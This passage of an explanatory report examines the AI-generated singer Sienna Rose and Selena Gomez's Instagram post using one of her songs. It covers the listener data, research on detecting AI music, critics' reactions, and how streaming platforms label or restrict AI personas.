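| She knew and did not mind | The song stays, or goes only because of criticism | Fits if criticism was the reason |
| She had heard doubts and ignored them | The doubts were easy to come across before 12 January | Fits poorly; few people seem to have heard them |

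The song disappeared at about the time people began pointing out that the singer might be AI-generated. This is weak evidence that Gomez hadn't known, because someone who had known all along might also have removed it to end an embarrassing story. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten people who hadn't known would remove the song, as would seven in ten who had. If both possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand, the removal would shift the odds only to nine to seven in favor of her not having known.

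The song's removal is stronger evidence against one version of the third explanation, in which Gomez knew the singer was AI and was willing to defend using AI music, because she could then have left the song in place.

The later removal shows, at most, that someone with access to the account had learned of the doubts by 13 or 14 January. It doesn't show what that person knew on the 12th, or whether they picked the song. Air Mail wrote that Gomez removed it after the online comments, but cited no new evidence that she did so herself.

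### What someone could have found out on 12 January

A person choosing the song on Instagram would probably have seen little more than its title and the singer's name. None of the coverage describes an AI notice there, and Rose's Spotify biography didn't mention AI.

Someone who looked up the album with "Where Your Warmth Begins" on Deezer might not have seen a warning either. Stereogum found Deezer's tag on only one album that week, and that album didn't include the song.

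According to Stereogum, people were already speculating in 2025 that Sienna Rose was AI. IBTimes UK quotes several Reddit comments to the same effect. One user noticed that Spotify's list of similar acts was "full of RnB AI artists", all of whom had released music only in 2025. Another had become sceptical of Sienna Rose after learning that a different act, Moon Soul, was AI. The comments are undated, though, and at least one was probably written too late to show what people suspected before Gomez used the song. Its writer took "5 seconds" to recognise the act as AI on Apple Music but mentions not having read "the article yet", so an article about Sienna Rose was already circulating.

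The doubts about Sienna Rose don't seem to have been widely known. Ahmed, the X user who pointed out Gomez's song, was "pretty sure nobody knows it's an AI artist". He could have been wrong, but The A.V. Club's writer had never heard of Sienna Rose before the day of the article. Someone who followed arguments about AI music might have known about her by 12 January, but most people who came across the song would not have.

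The A.V. Club thought Sienna Rose was "about as obvious" as an AI artist can get. It cited generic album covers, song titles with a slightly new-age feel, hollow production and a biography that read like ChatGPT's work. But its writer judged the act after people had identified it as AI. A Spotify biography also doesn't help someone who picks a song on Instagram, and plenty of human singers have generic album covers. TechRadar, which was also sure the act was AI, found the music convincing "at first glance".

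The videos with the changing painting and the vacant podcast host were probably not available yet either, because Air Mail says an Instagram account for Rose appeared around the time of the post and the song's removal.

### Whether a singer would have heard the difference

Much of the discussion about whether listeners can recognize an artificial voice goes back to a survey that Deezer (2025) published in November 2025, two months before Gomez's post. In that survey, 97% of respondents failed a listening test that asked them to pick out the AI songs. Gomez might seem more likely than most people to notice an artificial voice, because she has made records for well over a decade.

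The polling company Ipsos ran the survey online from 6 to 10 October 2025. It questioned 9,000 adults aged 18 to 65 in the United States, Canada, Brazil, the United Kingdom, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, with quotas to make each national sample representative. Each person heard three tracks, two AI-generated and one human-made, and had to say which were fully AI-generated. Deezer, which paid for the survey, had an interest in the result because it promotes its own detector and labels.

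Terrence O'Brien explained in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*, an article for the technology site The Verge, that the 97% included anyone who misjudged even one of the three tracks.

Strict scoring can't fully explain the result. If the respondents had heard no difference and guessed, about 12.5% of them, or 1,100 of the 9,000, would have got all three tracks right. Only 3%, or about 270, did. Something about these tracks must have pushed people towards wrong answers.

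O'Brien's own small test suggests that some listeners second-guessed themselves. He played the same three tracks to ten people. They got 43% of the individual judgements right, and one person got all three. Several told him that one song was so obviously AI that they took it for a trap and answered that it was real. The choice of music may have mattered too. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), all three clips were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. Results for these clips are a weak guide to how people would judge a new soul ballad.

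So the survey doesn't mean that Gomez had a 97% chance of failing to recognise one song as AI. Other studies show that the chance depends heavily on the generator. In *SONICS*, a 2024 study of AI songs, people listened to 25-second clips, about as long as Instagram's default. They recognised 82% of the songs from Suno v3.5 as AI, but only 23% of those from one Udio model. Pex thought that Suno had most likely made Sienna Rose's songs, but Suno had released newer versions by the time those songs came out.

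*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) tested whether listeners could tell AI songs from human ones, using AI songs that Suno users had shared on Reddit between July 2023 and February 2025. The 308 listeners heard pairs of songs, one by AI and one by an independent human artist, but weren't told that each pair contained exactly one of each. When they picked one of the two as AI, they were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many picked neither, called both AI or couldn't decide, and if those answers count as wrong, only 34% of answers were right.

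When the two songs were very alike, listeners who chose one were right 66% of the time, and 75% when the songs had lyrics. With randomly matched songs, they were right 53% of the time, no better than guessing. Someone choosing music for an Instagram post usually hears a song without a similar human-made one to compare it with.

In the study's main statistical model, people who had played an instrument for more than ten years had about 3.5 times the odds of a right answer compared with those who had played for less than a year. That would raise a listener's chance from 50% to about 78%. In a simpler model that left out formal music education, the odds were only 1.7 times as high, which would raise the chance to about 63%. Formal music education brought no clear benefit. Knowing about AI music services multiplied the odds by about 2.4 in the main model.

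Two other studies of musical listeners had different results. *A Comprehensive Survey for Evaluation Methodologies of AI-Generated Music* (2023) describes an older test in which 117 people, grouped by their experience of classical music, tried to tell human compositions from those of five models. The more musically sensitive listeners did better. But Chang and Jing (2026), in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, found that 71 musically trained people were close to guessing when they sorted short melodies into AI, human and collaborative work. They labeled even the human melodies correctly only 45% of the time, compared with 33% for random answers.

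A singer might be better at recognizing AI in a finished song than in a bare melody, because a song has a voice to judge. Figueiredo and colleagues found that listeners who answered correctly were more likely to mention the vocals, the sound or the production. One participant thought a voice was artificial partly because it never seemed to move between head and chest voice, the higher and lower registers taught in vocal training. Gomez presumably knows that difference well. But the study measured years of playing an instrument, and none of these studies tested professional singers separately.

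Research on speech gives some reason to doubt that a trained ear can reliably detect AI voices. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites one experiment in which listeners spotted 73% of fake voices, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. In another, people asked whether a voice was AI-generated were right about 60% of the time. Some traces of AI in music may be inaudible to anyone. Gabriel Meseguer-Brocal, a researcher at Deezer, said of the errors that generators introduce, "They’re not perceptual, we cannot listen to them", according to The Star.

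All these participants also knew to look for AI. Someone choosing background music has no such warning and may play only a few seconds of a song on a phone. Most people don't expect to run into AI music either. In Deezer's survey, 58% of streaming users believed their service had never recommended a fully AI-generated song to them, and another 25% weren't sure.

A professional singer could therefore easily have used "Where Your Warmth Begins" without noticing anything wrong. Instagram also had little information about the act, so whoever chose the song most likely didn't know the singer was AI. If an assistant chose it, Gomez may not have listened to it closely, and her ear for voices would not matter.

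### What Gomez had said about AI in 2023

Gomez had commented on AI music at least twice before, both times in 2023. On 16 June that year, an Instagram account posted the Weeknd's song "Starboy" with an AI imitation of her voice, according to American Songwriter. She noticed it nearly two months later. NECN's *Who says Selena Gomez isn't a stargirl?* reports that her whole comment was "Scary."

At a conference on music and health in West Hollywood that September, she discussed AI with Lucian Grainge, the head of Universal Music Group, and the businesswoman Arianna Huffington (Los Angeles Times, 2023). The News International quotes her as saying "It terrifies me, to be honest, the whole AI thing". She didn't think AI could replace what a human being writes, or that anyone in her field wanted "to lean on a computer" to tell their story.

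Gomez's "Starboy" comment was about a copy of her own voice, a more personal matter than an original song by an invented singer. The comment was also only one word, so its tone is unclear. Her conference remarks are more relevant because they concern how music is made, and they make it somewhat less likely that she knew Sienna Rose was AI and didn't mind. But they were more than two years old by January 2026, and her views may have changed. They also show that she had known since 2023 that software could imitate a singer, but not that she suspected Sienna Rose was AI.

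## Whether the post made Sienna Rose more popular

Gomez's post drew public attention to Sienna Rose and sped up the argument over whether she was real. It is much less certain that the post increased plays of her songs, because the act already had a large audience and several other things were bringing in listeners that week.

The BBC reported, in a story carried by FBC News, that the post took "interest in Rose and her identity to a new level". The quote refers to how much people were talking about her. The report doesn't compare her plays or listeners before and after the post.

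### Attention and scrutiny

The timing supports the BBC. No news article about Sienna Rose from before 12 January has turned up, but several appeared within a week of the post. Stereogum said Gomez had "reignited" the chatter about Rose's music.

Gomez's post most likely brought scrutiny of Sienna Rose forward, but reporters would probably have noticed the act soon anyway. Ahmed's message on X began with the three songs on the chart and mentioned Gomez afterwards. VOI, Geo News and The Post Millennial's *Fake AI singer on Spotify has nearly 3 MILLION listeners* covered Sienna Rose without mentioning Gomez. VOI attributed the worldwide discussion to her listener count, and Geo News presented her as a rival to Olivia Dean.

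People who read that a singer may be fake might play a song to judge for themselves, as TechRadar's writer did, and Spotify counts them as monthly listeners just as it counts fans. Some of the growth after 13 January could therefore have come from curious people who had never seen Gomez's pictures.

### Listeners, plays and chart positions

No listener count from before 12 January has turned up either, so the earliest one available is from two days after the post. Another count on 14 January was 2.6 million, slightly lower than Consequence's.

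| Date in 2026 | Monthly listeners on Spotify | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 January | 2.7 million | Consequence |
| 17 January | nearly 3 million | Headline in the music magazine NME |
| 18 January | more than 3.1 million | VOI |
| 21 January | more than 3.2 million | The Star |
| Undated, probably late January | 3.4 million | TikTok news account quoted by iMusician |
| Undated, after the BBC's report | 3.6 million | TechRadar |
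| Undated peak | near 4 million | RouteNote, from an unnamed tracking service |
| September | about 438,000 | RouteNote |

Most of Sienna Rose's Spotify audience was almost certainly there before Gomez posted. Spotify counts monthly listeners over 28 days, so the count of 2.7 million on 14 January went back to 18 December. Gomez's post had been up for only about three of those days. To account for even half of the listeners, it would have had to bring Sienna Rose 1.35 million new ones in that time, slightly more than the number of people who had liked the post when The A.V. Club wrote about it. Hearing the song on Instagram didn't count, so each of them would have had to find her on Spotify and play something.

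The post could still have contributed to the later growth. The listener count rose by roughly 400,000 between 14 and 18 January. If 20 million people saw the pictures and one in 50 of them played a song, that would have been enough to add 400,000 listeners. But nobody has reported how many people saw the pictures, and there is no direct evidence that the post had a large effect.

Plays of "Into the Blue", which was not the song Gomez used, also rose quickly. The BBC reported more than five million on 17 January. By 24 January at the latest, the total had passed 6.5 million, according to Agustin's *Sienna Rose and the AI that fooled our ears* and IBTimes UK. Both totals are rounded, but they suggest about 1.5 million plays in a week, or 214,000 a day, around five times the song's daily average since its release in September. Nobody has published the song's daily plays for early January, so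 the surge may have begun before the post.

The chart evidence is thin too, and none of the coverage gives daily positions. The American version of the Viral 50, which ranks songs whose plays and shares are rising fast, already had three Sienna Rose songs by 13 January. TechRadar later said she was "nearly topping" the chart, and iMusician quoted a TikTok account that said two of her songs were on the global version. IBTimes UK and Rude Vulture's *AI Artist Goes Viral Until Fans Realize She Never Existed* both said she had topped the chart three times, but this is probably a garbled account of her having three songs on it.

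Gomez had posted at most two days before Ahmed's message, so her post had little time to put "Into the Blue" and "Safe With You" on the chart, unless many viewers went to Sienna Rose's Spotify page and played those songs as well. The post could more plausibly have lifted "Where Your Warmth Begins", because one busy day might affect a chart of fast-rising songs. But the song could equally have been on the chart already, which might be how whoever prepared the post found it.

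### What else was bringing in listeners

Spotify itself was recommending Sienna Rose. The BBC quoted an X user who said Spotify recommended Sienna Rose "within two days" of their starting to listen to Olivia Dean. *ChatGPT Has a Place on Your Playlist*, an article in the Boston College student newspaper The Heights, reported that many listeners had found the singer through Discover Weekly, Spotify's automated playlist of new songs for each user. The article gave no figures, but it is consistent with the other accounts.

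According to iMusician, when a song gets more plays, shares and saves, recommendation systems are more likely to offer it to other people, whose plays can lead to further recommendations. A burst of interest from Gomez's followers could have started or strengthened this cycle. Growing interest in Dean, who had recently been nominated for the Grammy for Best New Artist and went on to win it, could have done the same. If Spotify was recommending Sienna Rose to Dean's listeners, Sienna Rose would have gained listeners as Dean's audience grew.

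The widely viewed TikTok video in which the supposed singer answered the rumours also used "Where Your Warmth Begins" as its soundtrack, so people who looked up the song after mid-January may have heard it there rather than in Gomez's post.

iMusician also thought it likely that bots, programs that play songs automatically, were behind some of the early activity. It gave no evidence about Sienna Rose in particular, though it noted that Deezer had stopped paying for 85% of the plays of AI-generated music on its service. A quote in Agustin's article counts against the idea. Clovis McEvoy, writing for the World Intellectual Property Organization, explained that fraudsters now spread fake plays over huge numbers of songs, a few thousand plays each, because an unknown song with millions of plays attracts suspicion. "Into the Blue" is just such a song. There were clearly many real listeners as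 well, since people kept describing how they had found and enjoyed the music.

### The figures that would settle it

Daily play counts for the three charting songs through January would be the best evidence of the post's effect. Spotify gives these figures to whoever manages an artist's page, along with a rough breakdown of where the plays came from. Nobody has published them for Sienna Rose.

Gomez's post featured only "Where Your Warmth Begins", while recommendations and news about Sienna Rose should have increased plays of "Into the Blue" and "Safe With You" as well. Those two songs can therefore serve as a comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Where Your Warmth Begins" had 20,000 plays the day before the post and 50,000 the day after, while plays of the other two songs rose by 10%. Without the post, the song would probably have had about 22,000 plays, so a reasonable estimate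 of Gomez's effect that day would be 28,000 plays.

The comparison would work best for the first day or two, before the news articles appeared. If the post caused the song's lead over the others, that lead should also have shrunk once the song disappeared from her post.

The estimate would be too low if people found Sienna Rose through Gomez and then played "Into the Blue", because that would add plays to the comparison song. It would be too high if the TikTok video appeared in the same few days.

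The post may have had only a modest direct effect. Rude Vulture reported seven million plays for "Into the Blue" and nearly three million each for "Safe With You" and "Breathe Again", and didn't list "Where Your Warmth Begins" among the hits. This is weak evidence, because the article is undated and doesn't claim to rank every song. But if Gomez had sent millions of people to the song, it would probably have been among the act's most played.

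### £2,000 a week or £2,000 a day

Estimates of the act's earnings differ by a factor of seven. The BBC put its royalties at £2,000 a week, Geo News at £2,000 a day, and The Post Millennial, citing the newspaper Metro, at more than $2,500 a day. None of them explains the calculation, but the estimates can be roughly checked against the play counts.

Digital Journal (2025) published estimates by the ticket company SeatPick of what AI acts had earned on Spotify. The act in tenth place, Obscurest Vinyl, had 5,557,709 streams and £15,116.97 in royalties, which works out at £0.00272 a stream. At that rate:

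| Figure | Streams a week | Royalties a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BBC estimate, whole act | about 735,000 | £2,000 |
| Geo News figure, whole act | about 5.1 million | £14,000 |
| "Into the Blue" alone, 17 to 24 January | about 1.5 million | about £4,100 |

A different rate doesn't change the result much. *The Most Streamed and Top-Earning AI Music Artists*, a July 2026 study by Kapwing, used $0.004 a stream. At that rate, earning $2,500 a day would take about 4.4 million streams a week.

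The BBC's estimate of £2,000 a week looks too low for late January. "Into the Blue" alone was probably earning about twice that. The estimate also looks low compared with the listener count. It corresponds to about 2.9 million streams in four weeks, but more than 3.2 million people each played at least one song in the four weeks to 21 January. The estimate may be an average over the months since September, when the audience was smaller.

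The daily figure looks too high. It would require those 3.2 million people to play more than six songs each in four weeks, which is a lot for an audience that came largely through recommendations. If "Safe With You" and "Breathe Again" were growing in proportion to their totals, the three songs would have had about 2.8 million plays a week and earned about £7,600. The rest of the catalogue would have had to earn another £6,400 for the daily figure to be right. The act's earnings in late January were probably between the two estimates, and the label and distributor may have taken a share before the money reached whoever made the songs.

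### After people found out

Consequence predicted on 14 January that if Sienna Rose followed the same path as The Velvet Sundown and Xania Monet, her listener count would drop as more people learned she wasn't human. At first the count rose instead, from 2.7 million to at least 3.6 million, while news sites around the world reported that she was probably AI.

This doesn't show that listeners didn't care, because the monthly listener count is slow to reflect a loss of interest. Someone who played one song on 13 January and never returned stayed in the 28-day count until 9 February. The count can also keep rising while fewer new people arrive each day. Suppose 20,000 people a day discovered the act in late December and 120,000 a day in mid-January, and each listened only once. As the December listeners dropped out, the count would grow by 100,000 a day. If the news then cut the number of newcomers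 to 60,000 a day, the count would still grow by 40,000 a day until the busier January days began to drop out.

Sienna Rose's audience did fall, as Consequence had predicted. By September 2026 the act had about 438,000 monthly listeners, 84% fewer than at the time of the prediction and 89% fewer than the reported peak of nearly four million. It is unclear when the decline began. The Heights reported two million listeners some time after the Grammys in February, which would suggest an early drop, but the same article misreported the BBC's weekly royalty estimate as monthly, so its listener figure may also be wrong.

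The Velvet Sundown's monthly listeners fell by a similar proportion, 91%. iMusician gives the band's reported peak in 2025 as about 1.4 million, and Kapwing found 123,007 a year later.

Consequence was therefore right about the decline, but not necessarily about its cause. Songs by human singers also go viral and fade, and nobody has compared Sienna Rose's decline with that of human acts who were on the Viral 50 in the same week. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes a study by the data company Luminate which found that listeners were also turning against AI music in general, but Luminate didn't ask them why.

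Spotify's exclusion of AI personas from its recommendations may have contributed as well, if it had taken effect by the time RouteNote checked the count. The company also said it had removed 50 million "slop and spam" tracks from recommendations (Holt, 2026, *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem*), but nobody has reported whether any of Sienna Rose's songs were among them. An act that gained so many listeners through recommendations could lose them if Spotify stopped recommending its songs, even if most of them never learned that the singer was AI.

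## How listeners, critics and Spotify reacted

Most critics blamed Spotify for recommending Sienna Rose, or her unknown makers for passing her off as a real woman. Few blamed Selena Gomez. Her post drew reporters to the story, but most gave her only a sentence or two. In *Spotify Is Seriously Playing With Fire*, Gizmodo wrote that Gomez had "shouted out" the singer and later removed her "plug", which overstates what she did. The rest of the article was about Spotify's prices and policies. Kadish Morris (2026) criticised the act at length in *Is pop star Sienna Rose really a singer?* without mentioning Gomez.

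### The argument that Gomez should have been more careful

The clearest criticism of Gomez came from The A.V. Club, which had hoped that "someone with an actual career in music" would be "slightly more careful" about giving AI acts a platform. The criticism was one sentence in a short article that also complained about "how willing most listeners are to consume it without question". None of the coverage describes a campaign against her or demands for an apology.

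The argument works only if AI acts harm human musicians and using a song in a popular post helps the act. It also depends on a working musician having more reason than an ordinary user to check a song's origins, and on that check being likely to turn up evidence.

Gomez's post could plausibly harm other musicians. Spotify pays AI acts from the same pool of money as human ones, as the Irish music site Nialler9 points out in *Spotify to start tagging AI artists on the platform*, so every play of "Into the Blue" slightly reduces everyone else's share. Musicians also compete for limited attention, and LaineyGossip felt for those "hoping for a reshare from someone like Selena Gomez". The post gave Sienna Rose publicity, but its effect on her plays is unclear. It also seems fair to expect more care from a musician with 400 million followers than from someone posting for friends, because the song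 reaches far more people and checking takes the same few minutes.

But anyone who checked on 12 January whether Sienna Rose was human would probably have found little. Her Spotify page had a blue tick and a biography that didn't mention AI. The Heights said that a few listens, a look at the profile and "at most, a brief Google search" would expose acts like her, but this was published after the January news articles, which such a search would have brought up. LaineyGossip said it couldn't "fault" people for not checking, and gave Gomez as an example. It added that until very recently nobody would have thought to check whether a musician was human.

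The A.V. Club's point is therefore better as advice for future posts than as blame for this one, especially since whoever chose the song most likely didn't know the singer was AI.

### Listeners who liked the songs

Many listeners had enjoyed the music and felt let down. One wrote on Threads, "Please tell me she's real", according to the BBC report in FBC News. Another, on Bluesky, was disappointed because the music "isn't BAD", and agreed with someone who had said that it sounds soulless once you know where it came from.

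Other listeners noticed something odd without being told. The TikTok music critic Elosi57 liked the music but found it "very 'uncanny valley'", meaning unsettling because it is almost human. The critic then looked at the singer's profile and concluded that she was AI. The broadcaster Gemma Cairney wondered on BBC Radio 4 whether "some of the soul" was missing. She also thought the photographs looked unreal, so she may have been listening for faults.

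Morris suggests that people care because they use music to manage their moods, and particular songs become part of their memories and their sense of who they are. Someone who has grown attached to a singer in this way loses something when they learn that the singer never existed. This explains the anger at being misled better than it explains a dislike of AI music itself, because fans of an openly artificial act know what they are getting attached to.

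Sienna Rose listeners who said they didn't mind are harder to find. Morris reports that when people learned about Solomon Ray, an AI gospel singer, some were outraged and others vowed to keep listening. For Sienna Rose, the evidence is mainly play counts. "Into the Blue" went from about 6.5 million plays on 24 January to more than 12 million by 6 March, or roughly 134,000 a day. That was slower than in the third week of January, but over three times the song's average before the news broke. Some people evidently kept playing it, though many may never have heard that she was AI.

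A label would warn people who object to AI-generated music without taking anything away from people who don't. About 80% of respondents in Deezer's 2025 survey wanted such music clearly labeled, according to MyJoyOnline, but opinion was more divided on filtering it out.

### The makers and the Black woman's face

Whoever runs Sienna Rose gave her a name, a face and a biography without mentioning AI. The Heights called this attempt to seem human "perhaps the most frustrating aspect of all". Telisha Jones, who openly presents the AI singer Xania Monet as her creation, has faced plenty of criticism, but not for trying to pass the singer off as human.

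The BBC put the cost of launching an act like Sienna Rose at "practically zero", and contrasted that with K-pop labels, which invest an average of $1 million a year in each member of a group. At that cost, makers can try several invented singers and keep the one that sells.

That may be why the maker changed the singer's appearance. Morris found it "very telling" that the maker switched to a Black woman when the earlier pictures weren't attracting enough listeners. Morris argues that African American communities created soul and R&B while facing oppression in the 1940s and 1950s, and that the music is founded on authenticity. An invented Black soul singer sells that authenticity without involving anyone who has lived the experience behind it.

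Morris also objects to how music generators learn. A producer chooses which old record to sample, often as a tribute, and a listener can trace the sample to its source. A generator blends so many recordings that its influences are much harder to trace, and the musicians who made those recordings may receive neither credit nor payment. *Plastic Roses*, a post on the blog Music Musings and Such, expressed anger about the effect on other artists. People had taken Sienna Rose for a new hope of Black neo-soul while real singers struggled to get heard.

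Morris is guessing at the makers' motive, though, and nobody knows whether they are Black. If they are, it would be wrong to accuse them of borrowing an identity that isn't theirs, but their invented singer would still compete with real Black singers for listeners.

### Why critics blamed Spotify

Maya Georgi of Rolling Stone called Sienna Rose and The Velvet Sundown "proof that AI musicians are running rampant" on Spotify. Stereogum wrote that Spotify had promised to clean up AI slop (mass-produced AI content) but wasn't "doing a great job". In The Times, the English composer Michael Price called the act "sickening" and said that listeners trust streaming services to offer them real musicians. Glenn McDonald, a former data engineer at Spotify, told the paper that the case had wider importance because Sienna Rose was "being promoted in the same space as real music".

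Price and McDonald objected more to Spotify recommending the songs than to its hosting them. A listener whose Olivia Dean playlist runs on into Sienna Rose has not chosen to hear an AI singer, unlike someone who searches for one. One such recommendation could also lead to others. The Heights found that the "Fans Also Like" section of Sienna Rose's page listed several more acts that looked AI-generated, including Imani Dawn, Aurora Lane and Let Babylon Burn.

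Gizmodo suggested that Spotify might not be able to tell which music was AI-generated. But Deezer had already flagged Sienna Rose's albums as AI-generated, so the technology existed, and The Heights concluded that Spotify was choosing not to act. Gizmodo published its article on the day Spotify announced that its US subscription would rise from $11.99 to $12.99 a month. Gizmodo warned that annoyed customers might switch to Apple Music, which didn't "seem to share the same problem", but it gave no evidence for this, and at least one Reddit user had come across Sienna Rose on Apple Music.

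LaineyGossip suspected a deliberate plan to replace human artists, who want royalties, with robots. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Spotify also pays royalties on AI songs and wouldn't save money just by replacing a human singer with Sienna Rose.

In January, Spotify responded with a statement to TechRadar about AI music in general, printed in *Spotify denies it’s pushing unwanted AI slop onto subscribers*. The company said that music can't always be sorted neatly into AI and human work, and that Spotify "does not promote or penalize tracks created using AI tools". This didn't answer the main complaint, because a system that bases its recommendations only on what similar listeners play can be neutral in this sense and still recommend Sienna Rose to millions of people.

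Some songs are hard to classify as human or AI-generated, such as one by a human singer with a generated drum part. David Hoffman, a Duke University professor who studies how AI music affects artists' livelihoods, thinks this is a poor excuse for doing nothing. According to MyJoyOnline, he thinks services should at least label fully AI-generated tracks and then see how big the remaining problem is. Sienna Rose's songs would have been among the easier ones to label.

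In its existing policy, dating from 25 September 2025, Spotify promised stricter action against impersonation, a new spam filter and a standard way to disclose AI in a song's credits, as Hot Press reported in *Spotify announces new policies embracing AI use in music* (2025). The policy allowed AI music unless it was "spam" or "slop".

Sienna Rose's run of at least 45 tracks began three days later, and it isn't clear that the tracks broke any of these rules. They resembled Olivia Dean's songs, but nobody has shown that they copied a particular singer's voice. Real people played and liked them, so they are hard to class as spam. The makers could also leave the AI disclosure blank. The Heights wrote that the policy required disclosure, but Nialler9 described the resulting feature, AI Credits, as voluntary.

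### Bandcamp's ban and the Swedish chart

On 13 January, the day an X user pointed out Gomez's song, Bandcamp announced that it would no longer allow music made "wholly or in substantial part" by AI. It asked users to report suspicious tracks, though TechRadar noted that some AI music could still get through. The phrase "in substantial part" is open to interpretation, and Bandcamp accepted that someone would have to judge individual songs.

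In Sweden, a chart-topping song lost its place in the chart after journalists discovered that its artist, Jacub, didn't exist. The BBC reported this on 17 January, when three of Sienna Rose's songs were still on Spotify's Viral 50. The Swedish decision was much narrower than Bandcamp's because it covered only whether the song could be ranked, not whether people could hear it.

When asked about Sienna Rose, Deezer told TechRadar that it kept AI-generated tracks available but tagged the albums they were on and removed fully AI-generated tracks from its recommendations and editorial playlists.

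Streaming services were receiving more and more AI-generated music. Deezer announced in November 2025 that AI-generated tracks made up 34% of its new music, or more than 50,000 a day, and this was still its latest figure in January. Nialler9 gives a later figure of roughly 39%, or more than 60,000 a day, and says the share jumped to that level in February from 18% in January. The 18% must have been out of date, since Deezer had already announced 34%. By June 2026 the share was 44%, according to ArtistDirect's *Human Musicians Reclaim AI-Generated Hit "Through My Soul"* (2026).

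Those daily counts imply that the number of other new tracks hardly changed, at a little under 100,000 a day, so the AI share rose because people uploaded more AI music. But these are shares of uploads, and many uploaded songs have almost no listeners.

### Spotify's AI Persona badge

During 2026 Spotify introduced several ways to tell listeners more about artists. AI Credits let artists say how they used AI in a song, and by August Spotify was receiving tens of thousands of them a day. According to Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists*, in April it launched Verified by Spotify, a badge for artists whose identity it has confirmed. Spotify said that verified profiles covered more than 99% of the artists its listeners "actively search". That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because many people found Sienna Rose through recommendations without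 searching for her.

On 11 August 2026 Spotify announced the AI Persona badge, as Carman reported in *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI* (2026). The badge applies to profiles that present a photorealistic, AI-generated human as the artist. Makers can declare this themselves, and Spotify also reviews profiles, starting with those above certain audience thresholds. According to Spotify for Artists guidance, a profile is labelled "AI Persona" if its maker declares it and "Likely AI Persona" if Spotify identifies it.

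An artist who receives the second version gets a notification and can confirm it or appeal. If the artist does nothing, the badge stays. Spotify makes the final decision and may review a profile again if the name, picture or biography changes. That rule is sensible for Sienna Rose, who has already been shown with three different faces.

The badge also means that, by default, Spotify leaves AI personas out of its automated recommendations and the playlists its editors make. Listeners can still search for them, and may get recommendations after following one. In January Spotify had said that it didn't penalise songs made with AI tools. The August rule is technically consistent with that, because it penalises an invented identity rather than the use of AI tools. It also lets Spotify avoid deciding which music counts as AI music.

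Nialler9 considered this the badge's main weakness. The site's example was "Rubberz", a viral song that the rapper Fenix Flexin released in June 2026. He denied for two months that it was AI-generated, until a co-founder of the AI music service Treblo said someone had made it there. Fenix Flexin is a real person with a real face, so he wouldn't get the badge. Acts with cartoon or abstract artwork wouldn't get it either, even if software made all their music. However, a human band that used photorealistic AI portraits would get it.

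Complete Music Update noted in *Spotify to start labelling “AI personas”* (2026) that the makers of AI personas also have little reason to declare themselves, because they would lose recommendations. It expected Spotify to mislabel some real artists too, particularly those with little social media presence or a lot of AI artwork. The appeals process may correct such mistakes, but the artist has to pursue the appeal.

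The rules differ considerably between services:

| Service | Treatment of AI music or AI personas | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bandcamp | Bans music made wholly or substantially by AI | Nialler9 |
| Deezer | Tags it, excludes it from recommendations, and deletes AI tracks that get no plays in six months | TechRadar; Complete Music Update |
| Qobuz | Forbids suppliers to deliver fully AI-generated music | Nialler9 |
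| Tidal | Doesn't let it earn money | Complete Music Update |
| Spotify | Badges AI personas and excludes them from recommendations, but still pays them | Spotify; Nialler9 |

Sienna Rose looks like a clear candidate for the badge. Her profile has shown photorealistic pictures of a woman who probably doesn't exist, and she still had about 438,000 monthly listeners in September. But it is unconfirmed whether her profile carries the badge. RouteNote described the profile that month without mentioning one, but may have checked before the badges appeared in mid-September. Spotify also hasn't said how large an audience triggers a review, so Sienna Rose could have fallen below the threshold as she lost listeners.

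Sienna Rose went from no known audience to 2.7 million monthly listeners in less than four months. If the badge and its threshold had existed in 2025, Spotify might not have reviewed her until its own recommendations had already made her popular.

### What someone choosing a song on Instagram would see

Even if Spotify had promptly given Sienna Rose an AI badge, whoever prepared Gomez's post would have seen it only by looking her up on Spotify. Spotify's *AI Persona Badging*, a help page for listeners, lists the artist's profile, the expanded artist details and the search results as the places on Spotify where the badge appears, with playlist rows "coming soon". Instagram's music library has its own song listings, and Spotify hasn't announced any plan to show its badges there.

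Artists submit AI Credits through a distributor, and distributors commonly supply the same song to several services, including Instagram, so the credits could in principle reach those services too. But they would help only if the song's maker filled them in and Instagram displayed them.

Meta, which owns Instagram, has its own AI labels for content that users post. It may require an "AI info" label on posts with realistic-sounding audio that was digitally created or altered. On 2 December 2026, Meta announced stricter enforcement. Realistic AI-generated images, video and audio now need a label, and Instagram limits the reach of posts without one, according to *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Dupré, 2026). Users can restore their reach by disclosing the AI or asking for a review. Hutchinson writes in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*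 (2026) that the change puts more of the burden on creators.

Marketing-Interactive's *Instagram tells AI-generated profiles to label up or lose reach* describes another Instagram label, "AI-generated profile", for accounts that feature an artificial person. Sienna Rose's account could qualify, but people can pick her song from the music library without visiting her account.

Neither Meta's published rules nor the reports about them mention a label for AI-generated songs in the library. It is also unclear from them how Instagram would treat a post like Gomez's today, which paired real pictures with realistic-sounding audio that software had very likely made. If the December rule covers library songs, the person posting would be responsible for labelling a song that Instagram had offered without a warning. If it doesn't, the same post could go up again without a label.

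YouTube went further in October 2026, when it began labeling AI-generated music in both its music service and its main app (Hutchinson, *YouTube labels AI-generated music*, 2026). That same month, Instagram began letting users generate songs with AI and send them to friends in private messages (Hutchinson, *Instagram adds AI songs to DMs*, 2026).
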